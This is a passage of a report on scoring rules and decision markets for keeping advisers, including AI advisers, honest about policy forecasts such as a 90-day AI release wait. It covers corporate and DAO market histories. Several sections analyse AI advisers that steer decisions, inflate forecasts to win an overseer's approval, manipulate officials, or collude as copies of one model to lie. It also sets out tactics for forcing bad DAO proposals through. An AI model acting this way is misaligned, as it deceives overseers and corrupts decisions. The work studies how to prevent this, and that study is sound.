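One repair is to drop the condition that the decision-maker always takes the best-looking option. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, have the decision-maker choose by lottery, giving every option some chance, and divide the score by the chance of the option that comes up. If option a has chance d(a), its forecast adds to the expected score

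d(a) × score(a) / d(a) = score(a)

The chances cancel out, so the adviser expects the same score as if the government could try every option and score every forecast. Steering the decision no longer helps. Suppose the government gives the better-looking option a 99% chance and the other 1%:

| How the government chooses and scores | Expected score if honest | Expected score if the adviser calls the wait hopeless |
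|---|---|---|
| Always takes the better-looking option | 0.2475 | 0.0475 |
| Takes the other option 1% of the time | 0.2455 | 0.0525 |
| Takes the other option 1% of the time and rescales the score | 0.2950 | 0.5975 |

The middle row shows that a small lottery isn't enough by itself. Even a much larger one can fail. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an example in which a third of decisions are made at random, yet a forecaster can cut their expected loss from about 0.24 to 0.22 by misreporting.

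In the 2014 article, Chen and colleagues compare the method to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that are less likely to be marked unless the assistant gives those questions proportionally more weight. No weighting can make students work on a question that has no chance of being marked. Chen and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, a decision market can fully reward honesty only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

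This method raises the standard deviation of the adviser's total score from 0.05 under ordinary scoring to about 2, because the government multiplies the score by 100 when the lottery picks an option that had a 1% chance. An honest adviser who gives "no wait" a 5% chance of success receives a penalty of 90.25 if the lottery picks that option and developers fix the flaw anyway. That happens once in 2,000 decisions, but it accounts for about 95% of the expected penalty on that forecast. An adviser who always called the better option hopeless would have a 58% chance of getting through 100 such decisions without a large penalty.

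Advisers who dislike risk may not tolerate this. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that a cautious analyst might report 50% whatever they believe, because under a common 100-point rule a 50% report earns 75 points regardless of the outcome. Multiplying the stakes by 100 makes reporting 50% more tempting.

The payer's budget limits how small an option's chance of being chosen can be. If the government could owe up to $2,000 for an option before rescaling and can pay at most $100,000, that option needs at least a 2% chance. With three such options, the government could give the favourite 96% and the others 2% each. With more than fifty, it couldn't afford the scheme.

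Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to run the same scheme with contracts that people can trade. A contract on an option with a 1% chance of being picked pays $100 if the lottery picks that option and the event happens. Traders pay up front, so they can always cover their losses, but they get no refund if the lottery picks something else. A bet on an unlikely option therefore has a small chance of a large payout and otherwise loses everything.

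As with the coin toss discussed earlier, the government must sometimes do what it believes is wrong, and advisers must believe that it will. Here a 1% lottery lowers the chance that developers fix the flaw by only half a percentage point, but the risk would be too great if one of the options could kill thousands of people. Chen and colleagues concede that a manager who risks hiring the slower of two developers to keep forecasters honest is "simply not credible".

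### Paying for the result

A government can avoid the lottery if it drops the symmetry condition and rewards success. Let Y be 1 if developers fix the flaw and 0 if they don't, and let p be the adviser's forecast for the option chosen. The government pays

Y − (p − Y)²

which is a bonus of 1 for success, minus the Brier score. An honest adviser who believes the chance is q expects q². That is 0.3025 if the government imposes the wait and only 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the adviser now wants the better option to win.

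Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every rule with this property amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the result. Here, a share would pay $1 if developers fix the flaw. The price starts at zero and rises continuously, by 50 cents for each share the adviser buys. An adviser who thinks a share is worth 55 cents stops buying at 1.1 shares, so the number they buy reveals their belief.

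But the government learns little else. Suppose it rates outcomes from 0 to 100, and the adviser recommends an option worth 50 on average. That option might be certain to score 50, or it might have an even chance of scoring 0 or 100. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no rule can strictly reward the adviser for revealing which is true without also giving them a reason to recommend the wrong option. An adviser paid for accurate detail would favour options whose details are easy to predict. Their example compares an excellent option that has many equally likely outcomes with a bad option whose outcome is certain. If the excellent option has ten possible outcomes, a version of the Brier score in which higher is better gives an honest adviser 0.1 for recommending it and 1 for recommending the bad option.

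Like decision markets, this method needs a measurable outcome that arrives soon enough to base payment on. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or their ability to report it honestly. For instance, an AI adviser whose pay depended on officials' satisfaction could earn more by manipulating them. An adviser who correctly recommends the wait also still loses money 45% of the time through bad luck.

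Using several advisers is harder. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that none of them should be able to bet against the project, because anyone who profits from failure has a reason to recommend an option that will fail. This restriction removes the profit that sceptics can make in a market by correcting an overoptimistic forecast.

### When the adviser has a stake in the decision

So far the adviser has cared only about the score, but Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers one who also cares which option is chosen. A mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park, but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster gets a kickback from the hall's owner, and so has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

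Boutilier's solution is to compensate the forecaster for the money they would lose by being honest. If the kickback is $200, the mayor pays an extra $200 whenever the ceremony is in the park. The forecaster then gains nothing from the choice of venue, so an ordinary proper score is enough to keep them honest.

The mayor has to know about the kickback, but a small error in estimating it does limited harm. Suppose the score is worth $10,000 per Brier point and the mayor's estimate is wrong by up to $100. Shading a forecast by e costs the forecaster $10,000 × e² on average, so a $100 error gives them no reason to shade it by more than ten percentage points.

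The method would work badly for the 90-day wait. An AI company that expected to lose $1 billion from the wait would need $1 billion in compensation to give honest advice, and every adviser would have a reason to exaggerate their stake. It's also unclear what to pay an AI adviser, because nobody can reliably measure its preferences, if it has any. Boutilier's mayor will see whether it rains wherever the ceremony takes place, so the forecast can be scored either way, but compensation alone doesn't help to score a forecast for an option that the government rejects.

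If compensation is impossible, the decision-maker can sometimes correct for the exaggeration. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies an AI agent that reports the chance that an action will succeed and wants permission to take it. Suppose an overseer wants to approve only actions with at least a 60% chance of success, and approval is worth 0.01 Brier points to the agent. The overseer should approve only reports of 70% or more. An agent that believes the chance is 60% expects to lose (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01 points by claiming 70%, which is what approval is worth. Agents with higher estimates will therefore report at least 70%, and agents with lower estimates won't. Agents with estimates between 60% and 70% inflate their reports, but the overseer approves the same actions as if every report were honest.

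This works only if approval isn't worth too much to the agent. If it were worth more than 0.16 Brier points, an agent whose real estimate was 60% would gain even by claiming 100%, and no approval threshold could separate good actions from bad ones. The calculation also penalises inaccurate reports about actions the overseer rejects, which requires some way to score those reports.

### Forecasting something the government will see anyway

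In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) get around the missing outcome by scoring advisers on how well they forecast the decision-maker's private evidence about the options. The decision-maker can check those forecasts whichever option they choose, so they can always take the best one. Reciprocal scoring, described earlier, uses the same idea but has advisers predict another team's forecast instead.

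In the example of the wait, the government might commission a study of each option and seal the results. Suppose each study returns a "promising" result two-thirds of the time if the option would work and one-third of the time if it wouldn't. An adviser who thinks an option has probability q of working should then forecast a "promising" result with probability (1 + q)/3. The adviser's forecasts would be 51.7% for the wait and 35% for no wait, and the government can use the formula to recover the adviser's probabilities that each option would work, 55% and 5%.

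Weaker evidence gives the adviser less incentive to be honest. An adviser who falsely called the wait hopeless would now forecast 33.3% instead of 51.7%, which would add 0.034 to their expected Brier score. If the government could see the real result of each option, the same lie would add 0.3025, nine times as much.

Advisers must also have their own evidence, related to the study's only because both depend on whether the option would work. Otherwise, as with reciprocal scoring, shared mistakes would earn good scores. If the study's results leaked, the forecasts would be worthless. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest two variants for decision-makers with no evidence of their own. In one, a single adviser receives a share of the profits for revealing what they know, and the other advisers forecast what that adviser will reveal. In the other, two advisers supply the evidence and are paid for agreeing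 with each other, with a penalty for agreeing blindly. Both variants fail if the advisers collude. Wang and Pfeiffer tested the basic method only in a simulation, where the advisers learned to do about as well as a calculation that used everyone's evidence.

### Two advisers scored against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and the rule of choosing the option that looks best, but adds a second adviser. Each adviser's final score is their own symmetric score minus the other's, so the two final scores sum to zero. The government judges each option by the more favourable of its two forecasts and picks the one that looks best.

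If the chosen option has a true chance q of success and the advisers forecast p₁ and p₂, adviser 1 expects to beat adviser 2 by

(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The term for the event's uncertainty cancels out because it affects both advisers equally, so neither can gain by steering the government towards a predictable option.

If both advisers call the wait hopeless, the government rejects it and each scores zero. But if one switches to an honest 55%, the government imposes the wait and that adviser expects to win by 0.55² = 0.3025. An adviser who exaggerates, getting the wait rejected by claiming a 90% chance of success without it, expects to lose to an honest rival by 0.85² = 0.7225.

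Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the government takes the best option and both advisers are honest about that option. Among symmetric scoring rules, only those in which one adviser's gain is the other's loss can achieve this.

The government still may not learn how much better the best option is. Both advisers must say 55% for the wait, but in equilibrium they could give "no wait" any chance below 55% without penalty. The wait's apparent effect could therefore be anything from almost nothing to 55 percentage points, even though the advisers believe it is 50. A government that had to weigh the benefit of waiting against the downsides of delaying AI would need the advisers' actual estimate.

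Hudson offers two ways to give advisers a strict incentive to be honest. The government could choose an option on which the advisers disagree whenever there is one, but then tiny differences between their forecasts would make the choice almost random. Or it could use a lottery limited to options it would be willing to take, which gives advisers a strict incentive to be honest about those options. Unlike the single-adviser scheme, this never requires the government to risk a terrible option.

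### Shared beliefs, collusion and copies of one AI

Hudson's theorem assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. If they don't, an adviser may again gain by steering. Suppose adviser 1 knows that the chances are 55% with the wait and 5% without it, while adviser 2 mistakenly believes they are 30% and 40%. If adviser 1 can predict adviser 2's forecasts, they have this choice:

| Adviser 1's forecast for the wait | Government's choice | Adviser 1's expected lead |
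|---|---|---|
| 55% (honest) | Wait | (0.30 − 0.55)² = 0.0625 |
| 0% (lie) | No wait | (0.40 − 0.05)² = 0.1225 |

Adviser 1 gains by lying because adviser 2's error about "no wait" is larger, and adviser 1 profits from that error only if the government chooses "no wait". This is the same trick as in the solar and wind example. Human experts on AI policy disagree widely, so the assumption of shared beliefs fits them poorly.

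It fits two copies of one AI model much better, but the theorem also assumes that each adviser treats the other's forecasts as fixed. Two copies with the same instructions may always give the same answers. Their scores then cancel whether they are honest, lying or wrong, and a copy that worked this out could lie without lowering its score. If the model had any reason to prefer that the government reject the wait, both copies could call it hopeless.

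In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, a paper on getting advisers to reveal which outcomes matter, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) suggest that one AI system can play both advisers without any incentive to collude, because it keeps no memory between roles. Without memory, one copy can't later repay another for going along with a lie, but both copies could still arrive at the same lie by the same reasoning. A government could use models from different companies instead, but those would know different things, which brings back the problem in the table.

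Training can avoid part of the difficulty. In one of Hudson's experiments, a model competed against a frozen copy of its own forecast. The scores always cancelled, but the copy was held fixed during each training step, so the model was still rewarded for moving towards the truth. In another version, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model to produce two different forecasts.

These experiments used an artificial problem with eight options and eight outcomes. Under ordinary scoring, the model learned to steer the simulated decision-maker's choice, so it became more accurate about the chosen option but less accurate about the options overall. Both competitive versions avoided this and led to better decisions. Hudson deliberately let the training reward forecasts for their effect on the decision, so the results show that competition can remove the incentive to steer the choice, but they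 don't show that AI models usually have that incentive.

### Forecasts that help to bring about what they predict

An adviser's forecast can also influence the outcome directly. A forecast of high inflation may lead people to raise prices, and a forecast that a bank will fail may start a run on it. Researchers call this performative prediction. This influence gives an adviser who wants a good score a reason to make the world more predictable. Hudson gives the extreme example that a dead person is easier to predict than a living one.

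Suppose the government publishes a forecast f of the chance that foreign AI companies will speed up their work if it imposes the wait. Each company is more likely to speed up if it expects the others to, so the real chance depends on the forecast and is, say, 0.1 + 0.8f. Only a forecast of 50% matches the real chance (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5), and its expected Brier score is 0.25. A forecast of 100% raises the real chance only to 90%, so it is too high, but it has a better expected score of 0.10. A single adviser would therefore score better by predicting a race and largely causing it.

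Suppose there are two advisers, the government publishes the average of their forecasts, and each adviser's score is their own result minus the other's. If both say 100%, each scores zero. If one switches to 50%, the published average falls to 75% and the real chance to 70%. The switcher is off by 20 points and the other by 30, so the switcher expects to win by 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. The only stable outcome is for both to say 50%, since neither then has a reason to switch. Neither adviser can win by making a race more certain, because that would help both equally.

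An AI model trained only to predict past events gets no reward for influencing events. Hudson suggests that it could still acquire a motive to influence them if it chose among possible forecasts by their expected score, or if developers or customers kept selecting the models with the best records. If each forecast is conditional on a policy, it can't affect the outcome by changing which policy is chosen, because the question already specifies the policy. But companies can still react to the forecast itself, as they do here.

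Scoring advisers against each other also doesn't select between two forecasts when each would come true if people believed it. A bank may survive if everyone expects it to, and may face a run if everyone expects one. If both advisers predict a run and one dissenting forecast wouldn't be enough to stop it, an adviser who predicted survival instead would lose to the other, and the bank would still fail.

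## What happened when organisations used decision markets and forecasts?

Most schemes for keeping advisers honest have been proposed but not tried, and few organisations have run decision markets of any kind. Many of those that did had trouble attracting traders or keeping the support of the people in charge.

### Car features at Ford

In 2010 Ford ran a market on which new features its customers would want. A contract paid out if a focus group showed a set level of interest in a feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, at a stated price. Employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design could trade, and successful trades improved their chances in a lottery for $100 gift certificates.

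Focus groups are small and expensive, so Ford hoped to assess each feature more reliably by combining the group's reaction with the market's forecast of that reaction. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, so it never had to refund a bet. This avoided decision selection bias, but the market therefore had no influence on which features Ford tested.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed 5,996 trades on 48 features from the first 15 days. Prices below about 70 cents were much too high. A straight line fitted to the trades implies these success rates:

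| Price of the contract | Chance that the feature succeeded |
|---|---|
| 40 cents | 9% |
| 50 cents | 26% |
| 60 cents | 43% |
| 70 cents | 60% |
| 80 cents | 77% |

Higher prices did go with better results, so Ford could have used the market to rank features, but not to estimate each one's chance of success. A low price was an especially good reason to drop a feature, because traders overrated the weak ones. In 2011 Ford announced that trading had led it to leave a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum out of future models. Nobody can check whether that was right, because customers never had the chance to buy either feature.

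Cowgill and Zitzewitz first suspected that the trading software was responsible, because it started every contract at 50 cents. If few people traded, the price of an unpopular feature might not have had time to fall. But the pattern was much the same after a contract's 25th, 50th or 100th trade. Employees may have been too optimistic about the features, or may just have preferred buying to selling. The two explanations can't be distinguished with this data, because backing a feature always meant buying. The abstract of the published version, *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), mentions an optimism bias only at Google.

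Inexperience may also have contributed. In Ford's separate markets on weekly car sales, the early errors disappeared within 13 weeks. The feature markets might have improved too, but Ford changed their design after two weeks. The new contracts paid out according to their own final price, like the self-resolving markets described earlier. Cowgill and Zitzewitz couldn't obtain the focus-group results to compare with those prices. *Experience from hosting a corporate prediction market* (2013), an account of running Ford's markets, reports both strong and weak correlations between predictions and results. It also lists the traders' comments and the chance to get around bureaucratic limits as benefits.

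### Accurate forecasts that managers did not want

Companies have had more success with ordinary forecasting markets. Ford's sales markets had a mean squared error 25% lower than its expert forecaster's, though the gap could be luck (p = 0.10). Google's markets on demand for its products had an error 27% lower than forecasts derived from its experts' estimates, and that gap is very unlikely to be luck. But Google's experts were only helping to set up the contracts, so they may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecaster.

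Google's markets also provide evidence about manipulation, because employees could bet on whether their own projects would finish on time. Contracts on success were overpriced by about 24 percentage points, compared with a statistically insignificant 4 points for contracts on high demand. People working on a project, and their friends, were more likely than others to bet on good news. They may have been trying to impress management, but some of the optimism was probably sincere. Across Google's markets, the prices of contracts on good news rose by three or four points after a 2% rise in the company's shares, which looks more like a change of mood than a strategy. Other knowledgeable employees bet against the optimists, and the bias had almost disappeared by the end of the two-and-a-half-year study period.

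The prices seem to have influenced managers at least once. Google had failed for six quarters to hire a senior executive, and employees had bet heavily against success. At a company meeting, an executive joked about the "lack of brown-nosing" and announced a new plan, and Google filled the post that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to test such effects by randomly choosing which of Google's goals would get a market, but they calculated that the company had too few goals. An experiment would need nearly 800 to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of goals met.

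Cowgill and Zitzewitz also know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted markets that had predicted trouble with projects, one of which became a famous failure. Executives who expect disappointing results may not want them forecast. A falling price also spreads bad news among staff, and it can create inside information that a listed company has to disclose. Google avoided the disclosure problem by not running markets on the goals that mattered most for its share price, such as advertising revenue.

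Robin Hanson responded to praise for these markets by saying that the companies had discontinued them, according to the blog post *corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015). Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record at Google and many other companies. An agency that ran a market on its own 90-day wait could also be tempted to close it once the price became embarrassing, so somebody else should probably run it.

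### The market that the Pentagon cancelled

In the Policy Analysis Market, funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, traders would have bet on the consequences of American policy in the Middle East. Hanson, who worked on the design, describes it in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. For each of eight countries, traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, and American military and financial involvement every quarter. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there.

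The organisers had wanted to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit charged too much for judging how much instability had occurred in each country. They also had trouble getting people to trade. In an early trial, a dozen students trading for real money made only about a dozen trades in several days. The organisers then tested software that people could always trade with. Groups of six people had five minutes to set 255 prices, enough to cover every combination of eight yes-or-no events. The software gave the most accurate prices of the methods tested, but it needed a subsidy, and the $50,000 budgeted for this would have limited bets to a few tens of dollars.

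The market never opened. A hundred testers with $100 each were due to start on 1 September 2003, but on 28 July Senators Wyden and Dorgan called for the project to end. In his press release, *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government*, Wyden objected that bidders would profit from coups, assassinations and missile attacks. CNN Money's *Pentagon folds bets on terror* (2003) quotes Senator Carl Levin recalling that "our first reaction was that it was a hoax". The Pentagon cancelled the project on the morning of 29 July.

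Hanson says the senators' central accusation, that people could bet on individual terrorist attacks, was false. The assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack were only colourful examples in the background of a sample screen. But the misunderstanding is easy to explain, because DARPA's own press release, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), says the wider research programme was meant to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks".

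DARPA also asked whether people would keep trading if the authorities used the prices to prevent attacks. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an attack happens costs 10 cents, and an informed trader knows the real chance is 60%. If the trader's purchases alert the authorities, and they stop five out of six such attacks, the chance falls to 10% and the trader gains nothing on average. Contracts conditional on each possible response would reduce this problem.

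The market never opened, so it provides no evidence about accuracy. Its history does show how quickly politicians can turn against a market that pays people when something terrible happens. They could attack a market on AI accidents under the 90-day wait for the same reason.

### Choosing which experiments to repeat

Decision markets usually leave the losing options untested, so nobody can check their prices. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues tested both high- and low-priced options in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*. They gave each of 162 social scientists $50 worth of tokens to trade on 41 published experiments. Each experiment's contract paid out if a repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. The researchers promised to repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices, the 12 with the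 lowest, and two chosen at random from the other 17.

The random choice applied the lottery scheme described earlier, in which every option must have some chance of being chosen. Each of the 17 studies in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance, so a contract on one of them had to pay 8.5 times as much if the draw selected that study.

Ten of the 12 highest-priced studies replicated, compared with four of the 12 lowest-priced and neither of the two chosen at random. The gap between the top and bottom groups is large, but Holzmeister and colleagues treat it as only suggestive evidence (p = 0.036) because there were so few studies. The market's Brier score was 0.188, while always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25.

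A simple survey did nearly as well. Before trading began, the same people estimated each study's chance of replicating. Their average estimates scored 0.202, and the difference from the market could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The market had a clearer advantage in average absolute error (0.353 against 0.421, p = 0.03), but forecasters can improve their score on that measure by exaggerating their confidence, as explained earlier. The survey and the market also ranked the studies similarly (their forecasts had a correlation of 0.90). A research funder might therefore prefer the survey, which is much easier to organise.

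The result also depends on what counts as a successful replication. Under another measure, a replication fails if its effect differs significantly from the original one. Six of the 12 highest-priced studies failed by that standard, but only three of the lowest-priced did. Small original studies pass this test more easily because their imprecise estimates are compatible with many results. The traders weren't asked to predict this measure, so these failures don't show that their forecasts were inaccurate. But a funder who wanted to know whether the published effect sizes were right would have learned little from the prices.

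The experiment shows that a decision market with a lottery can work in practice, and that its prices were informative about the lowest-priced options as well as the highest-priced ones. Choosing a law is harder than choosing a study to repeat, because traders have to estimate the law's effect. In this experiment they had no causal effect to estimate, since repeating a study doesn't affect whether its finding holds up.

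### Organisations governed by a token's price

Some crypto organisations let decision markets control their money. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), people who hold a digital token share control of a common fund, often through software that carries out approved proposals automatically. Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026, puts the amount that decision markets govern at $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each. MetaDAO's governance of startups, mentioned earlier, is the best-known example. The total is evidence that people trust the method with real money, but it doesn't measure how much they trade or whether the approved proposals made the organisations more valuable.

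These organisations use a version of the called-off bets described earlier. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* analyses a design in which traders can buy or sell PASS and FAIL tokens. A PASS token becomes an ordinary token if the organisation approves a proposal, and a FAIL token becomes one if the organisation rejects it. In the post's examples, a proposal passes if the PASS token is worth at least 2% more than the FAIL token.

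A token's price is an unusually convenient measure of success. The winning contract turns into the token, so these markets don't need paid experts to judge outcomes, as the Policy Analysis Market did. Traders can settle up as soon as the organisation decides, rather than waiting years for a result, because the token's price already reflects what people expect of its distant future. The measure is also close to what most token holders want.

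Governments have no equivalent of a DAO's token price. The prices of a country's bonds and shares leave out most of what its citizens care about. Even for a DAO, the price doesn't reflect harm to outsiders, and it may be too coarse for small decisions. Suppose a DAO worth $2 million considers spending $50,000 on software that would add $70,000 to its value. The net gain of $20,000 is only 1% of the DAO's value, so the 2% rule would reject a good proposal.

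### How to get a bad proposal approved

The same forum post describes several ways a proposer can win approval without benefiting the organisation. One is to submit a risky proposal before its main uncertainty is resolved, as in the marketing campaign discussed earlier. The others don't depend on decision selection bias. All the numbers are hypothetical.

A proposer who promises work to a DAO may have a financial reason to do it only if enough traders bet against the proposal. Suppose the proposer asks for $300,000 for work that would cost them $180,000, and keeps the PASS token at $1.02 by buying whatever others sell. If they don't do the work, each token will be worth $0.99, so they lose 3 cents on each one they buy. If sceptics sell 4 million tokens, skipping the work costs the proposer $120,000, which is less than doing it. Above 6 million tokens, doing the work is cheaper, and the tokens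 are then worth what the proposer paid.

A proposer can also exploit token holders' reluctance to sell. For example, a proposer might request $1 million for unnecessary consulting, which would lower the token's value from $1.00 to $0.98. The proposer again supports the price at $1.02, losing 4 cents on each token bought, and still profits if others sell fewer than 25 million tokens. Holders who sell PASS tokens give up their stake in the DAO if the proposal passes, and many would rather accept a 2% loss. Letting outsiders bet against the token would help, but they may not be willing to risk enough money.

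Vague proposals can deter sceptics from trading. Suppose a proposer asks for $750,000 for a deal whose details are confidential. A sceptic who sells a million PASS tokens would gain $26,000 if the deal is bad but lose $60,000 if it is good. A sceptic who sees more than about a 30% chance that the deal is good should therefore stay out of the market, even if they think it is probably bad.

The last method is a threat. A company that supplies a DAO with trading services wants $500,000 for a renewal worth $100,000, and threatens to withdraw if the proposal fails. The threat lowers the price of the FAIL token from $1.00 to $0.965. The PASS token trades at $0.99, more than 2% above the FAIL token, so the proposal passes. The prices are accurate, because rejection would be worse once the threat has been made. Similarly, an AI company could threaten to leave the country if the government imposed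 the 90-day wait. The expected departure would then lower the market's forecast of national income under the wait, which would give other companies a reason to make similar threats.

A commenter on the forum argues that these attacks are less practical than they look, because traders would see approval of a bad proposal as a sign of more to come. For example, somebody once asked Kleros, another DAO, for an overpaid job. The job might have cost Kleros 1 or 2% of its value, but the commenter would have valued the token 5 to 10% lower if the DAO had approved it. If many traders reacted like this, supporting the price would become much more expensive. The counterargument is that approving one bad proposal doesn't make the next one easier to pass, because the same rule applies each time, so the approval might only reveal that the DAO was already vulnerable.

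These arguments describe possible attacks and don't show how often anyone has tried them. The post's recommended defences are enforceable contracts and human reviewers who reject vague or threatening proposals. But reviewers could block other people's proposals while letting their own through, so the DAO would again depend on people its members have to trust.

### Do forecasts change decisions without a market?

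Officials can also use forecasts without running a market. A public dispute over whether they do began in 2026, when a trader who had once topped Manifold's rankings urged donors to stop funding forecasting. The trader estimated that effective altruists, who try to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, had spent close to $100 million on it. The trader could find little evidence that any important decision had gone better as a result, whereas donors to other causes can point to lives saved from malaria or hens released from cages. Most of the money had gone to platforms and tools. The trader argued that if forecasts were so useful, more of it would go directly to forecasting teams or to subsidies for markets on important questions.

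The head of the Forecasting Research Institute said that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and that it had advised senior American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In the best public example, a modest one, a large funder cited the institute's 2022 tournament when it invited proposals for better AI benchmarks, and told the institute that the forecasts had played a part in its decision. Participants in the tournament had expected AI systems to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's impact.

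This is evidence that forecasts influenced a decision, but not that they improved it. It is also unclear whether forecasts improved decisions in the confidential cases. One critic thought the AI companies would have behaved the same way without the institute's advice, and another thought forecasters who underestimate the danger of AI could have made the policies worse. Testing either claim requires knowing what the companies planned before they saw the forecasts.

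The institute's head compares its work to that of think tanks, whose influence is also diffuse and hard to measure. The comparison is reasonable, but the public cannot judge the institute's strongest claims because the evidence is confidential. The institute has shown some of it to its funders, who know more than the public but also have past grants to justify. Officials could partly solve this problem by writing down their intended decision before seeing a forecast, recording what they did afterwards, and publishing both once the matter is no longer sensitive.

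A former British Treasury official who now runs forecasting workshops for governments gives more practical reasons why officials ignore forecasts. Many officials don't know which risks to worry about, so forecasters offer precise answers to questions that nobody in government has asked. A bare percentage may never reach a minister, because staff will send it back as too technical. Dozens of policy officials told the former official that they had no time for the big forecasting reports, or asked what the forecasting platforms were. The British government and American intelligence agencies have both closed their internal forecasting markets.

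The former official thinks that numbers are most useful for exposing disagreements that vague words hide. Two advisers who find that their estimates are 40 percentage points apart can look for the reason. This benefit doesn't require either forecast to be very accurate, and a Brier score wouldn't measure it. But the minister still needs to judge which adviser is more likely to be right, and a record of scored forecasts could help.

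Both the institute's head and the former official have a stake in the answer, because their organisations depend on funding for forecasting. A trial that gave forecasts to randomly chosen decision-makers and compared their results with those of the others would provide better evidence. A researcher who runs a platform for predicting social-science results knew of no completed trial like this, but was working on one. Google's experience suggests that such a trial would need hundreds of similar decisions, so grant-making would be a more promising place to start than national policy.

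## How could an AI's strategic memo be turned into a score?

A government that asks an AI adviser about the 90-day wait will probably get a memo, so somebody has to turn the memo's sentences into statements that can later be judged true or false. The table does this for an invented one-page memo. The adviser supplies the probabilities when asked, before the government decides.

| Line of the memo | What it becomes |
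|---|---|
| Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to its own models. | A fact to check now |
| The proposed law would let an agency lengthen the wait. | A fact to check now |
| With the 90-day wait, a serious AI incident is unlikely. | Forecast if the government adopts the wait: 8% by the end of 2028 |
| Without it, the risk is about twice as high. | Forecast if the government rejects the wait: 16% by the end of 2028 |
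| Longer testing will reveal dangerous flaws that developers would otherwise have missed. | Indicator: the register lists a severe flaw found after day 14 of a wait, by the end of 2028 (60%) |
| Some developers will try to get round the rule. | Indicator: the agency penalises a developer for passing off a new model as a minor update, by the end of 2028 (35%) |
| Foreign rivals may catch up. | Indicator: a foreign model leads a named benchmark on 31 December 2028 (25% with the wait, 20% without) |
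| The government should impose the wait. | A recommended action |
| The wait will make people less likely to lose control of AI by 2050. | Nothing |
| It will work because safety research is short of time, not computing power. | Nothing |
| Losing the lead to a foreign rival matters less than an accident at home. | Nothing |
| A cap on computing power would be harder to enforce. | Nothing |
| The underlying problem is that officials know less than developers. | Nothing |
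| A quiet first year would not prove that the wait was unnecessary. | Nothing |

Six of the memo's 14 lines (43%) cannot be turned into anything scorable, and even more go unscored in practice. If the government adopts the wait, two facts and four forecasts can be scored, leaving eight lines unscored. If it rejects the wait, there will be no register or fines, so only two facts and two forecasts can be scored, leaving ten unscored. The recommendation itself is not scored in either case.

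The six lines contain a causal claim, an explanation, a value judgement, a comparison with another policy, a diagnosis of the problem and a warning about how to read the evidence. They make up most of the argument for the wait. An official who cared more about foreign rivals than about accidents could accept every forecast in the memo and still reject its recommendation.

Real documents are also hard to convert. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) extracted 237 forecasts from 14 published documents on subjects such as Iran, Sudan and terrorism. Readers estimated the probability that each document implied, and separate raters judged what had happened. The researchers could settle only 187 forecasts. When two raters both gave a definite answer, they agreed 79% of the time. The study had already excluded forecasts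 conditional on another event, which a government needs to compare options.

Some people who wrote such documents told Lehner and colleagues that precision would stop them from expressing what they meant. One forecast was that Iran would end up "backing down" over its nuclear programme, which conveys that its leaders would accept something they had said they didn't want. A rule about signing an agreement by a certain date would lose that meaning. The memo's line about flaws also loses some of its meaning when made precise, because the developer might have found a flaw discovered on day 40 of a wait even without waiting.

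### Keeping advisers out of their own marking

The raters in that study judged the outcomes without seeing the documents. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) builds a system for paying advisers on this kind of separation. The system first converts each report into a fixed official record of its claims, forecasts, assumptions and sources. Two memos with the same content in different words should produce the same record, so advisers aren't paid more for persuasive phrasing. The government can use all the records when it decides. It then scores each adviser against a label, which is an official verdict on what happened. An adviser's own report is allowed to affect that label only by influencing the decision.

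For the question about flaws, the label depends on what counts as severe. If the adviser's memo argues that a certain type of flaw is severe, and agency evaluators who have read it then list a flaw of that type, the adviser has partly determined its own score. The agency could instead define "severe" in advance and use evaluators who haven't seen the memo. An AI evaluator should be a different model from the adviser, because AI judges tend to favour text they recognise as their own.

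Some influence will probably remain. Della Penna proves that honesty is still the adviser's best policy if

G > D + 2Lε

where

- G is the gain from honesty, the smallest amount by which an honest report's expected payment exceeds a dishonest one's when neither has influenced the label;
- D is the most that the adviser could gain, apart from the payment, by changing the decision;
- L is the largest difference that the label can make to the payment;
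- ε is the largest difference between the actual evaluator and an uninfluenced one in the probability of any verdict.

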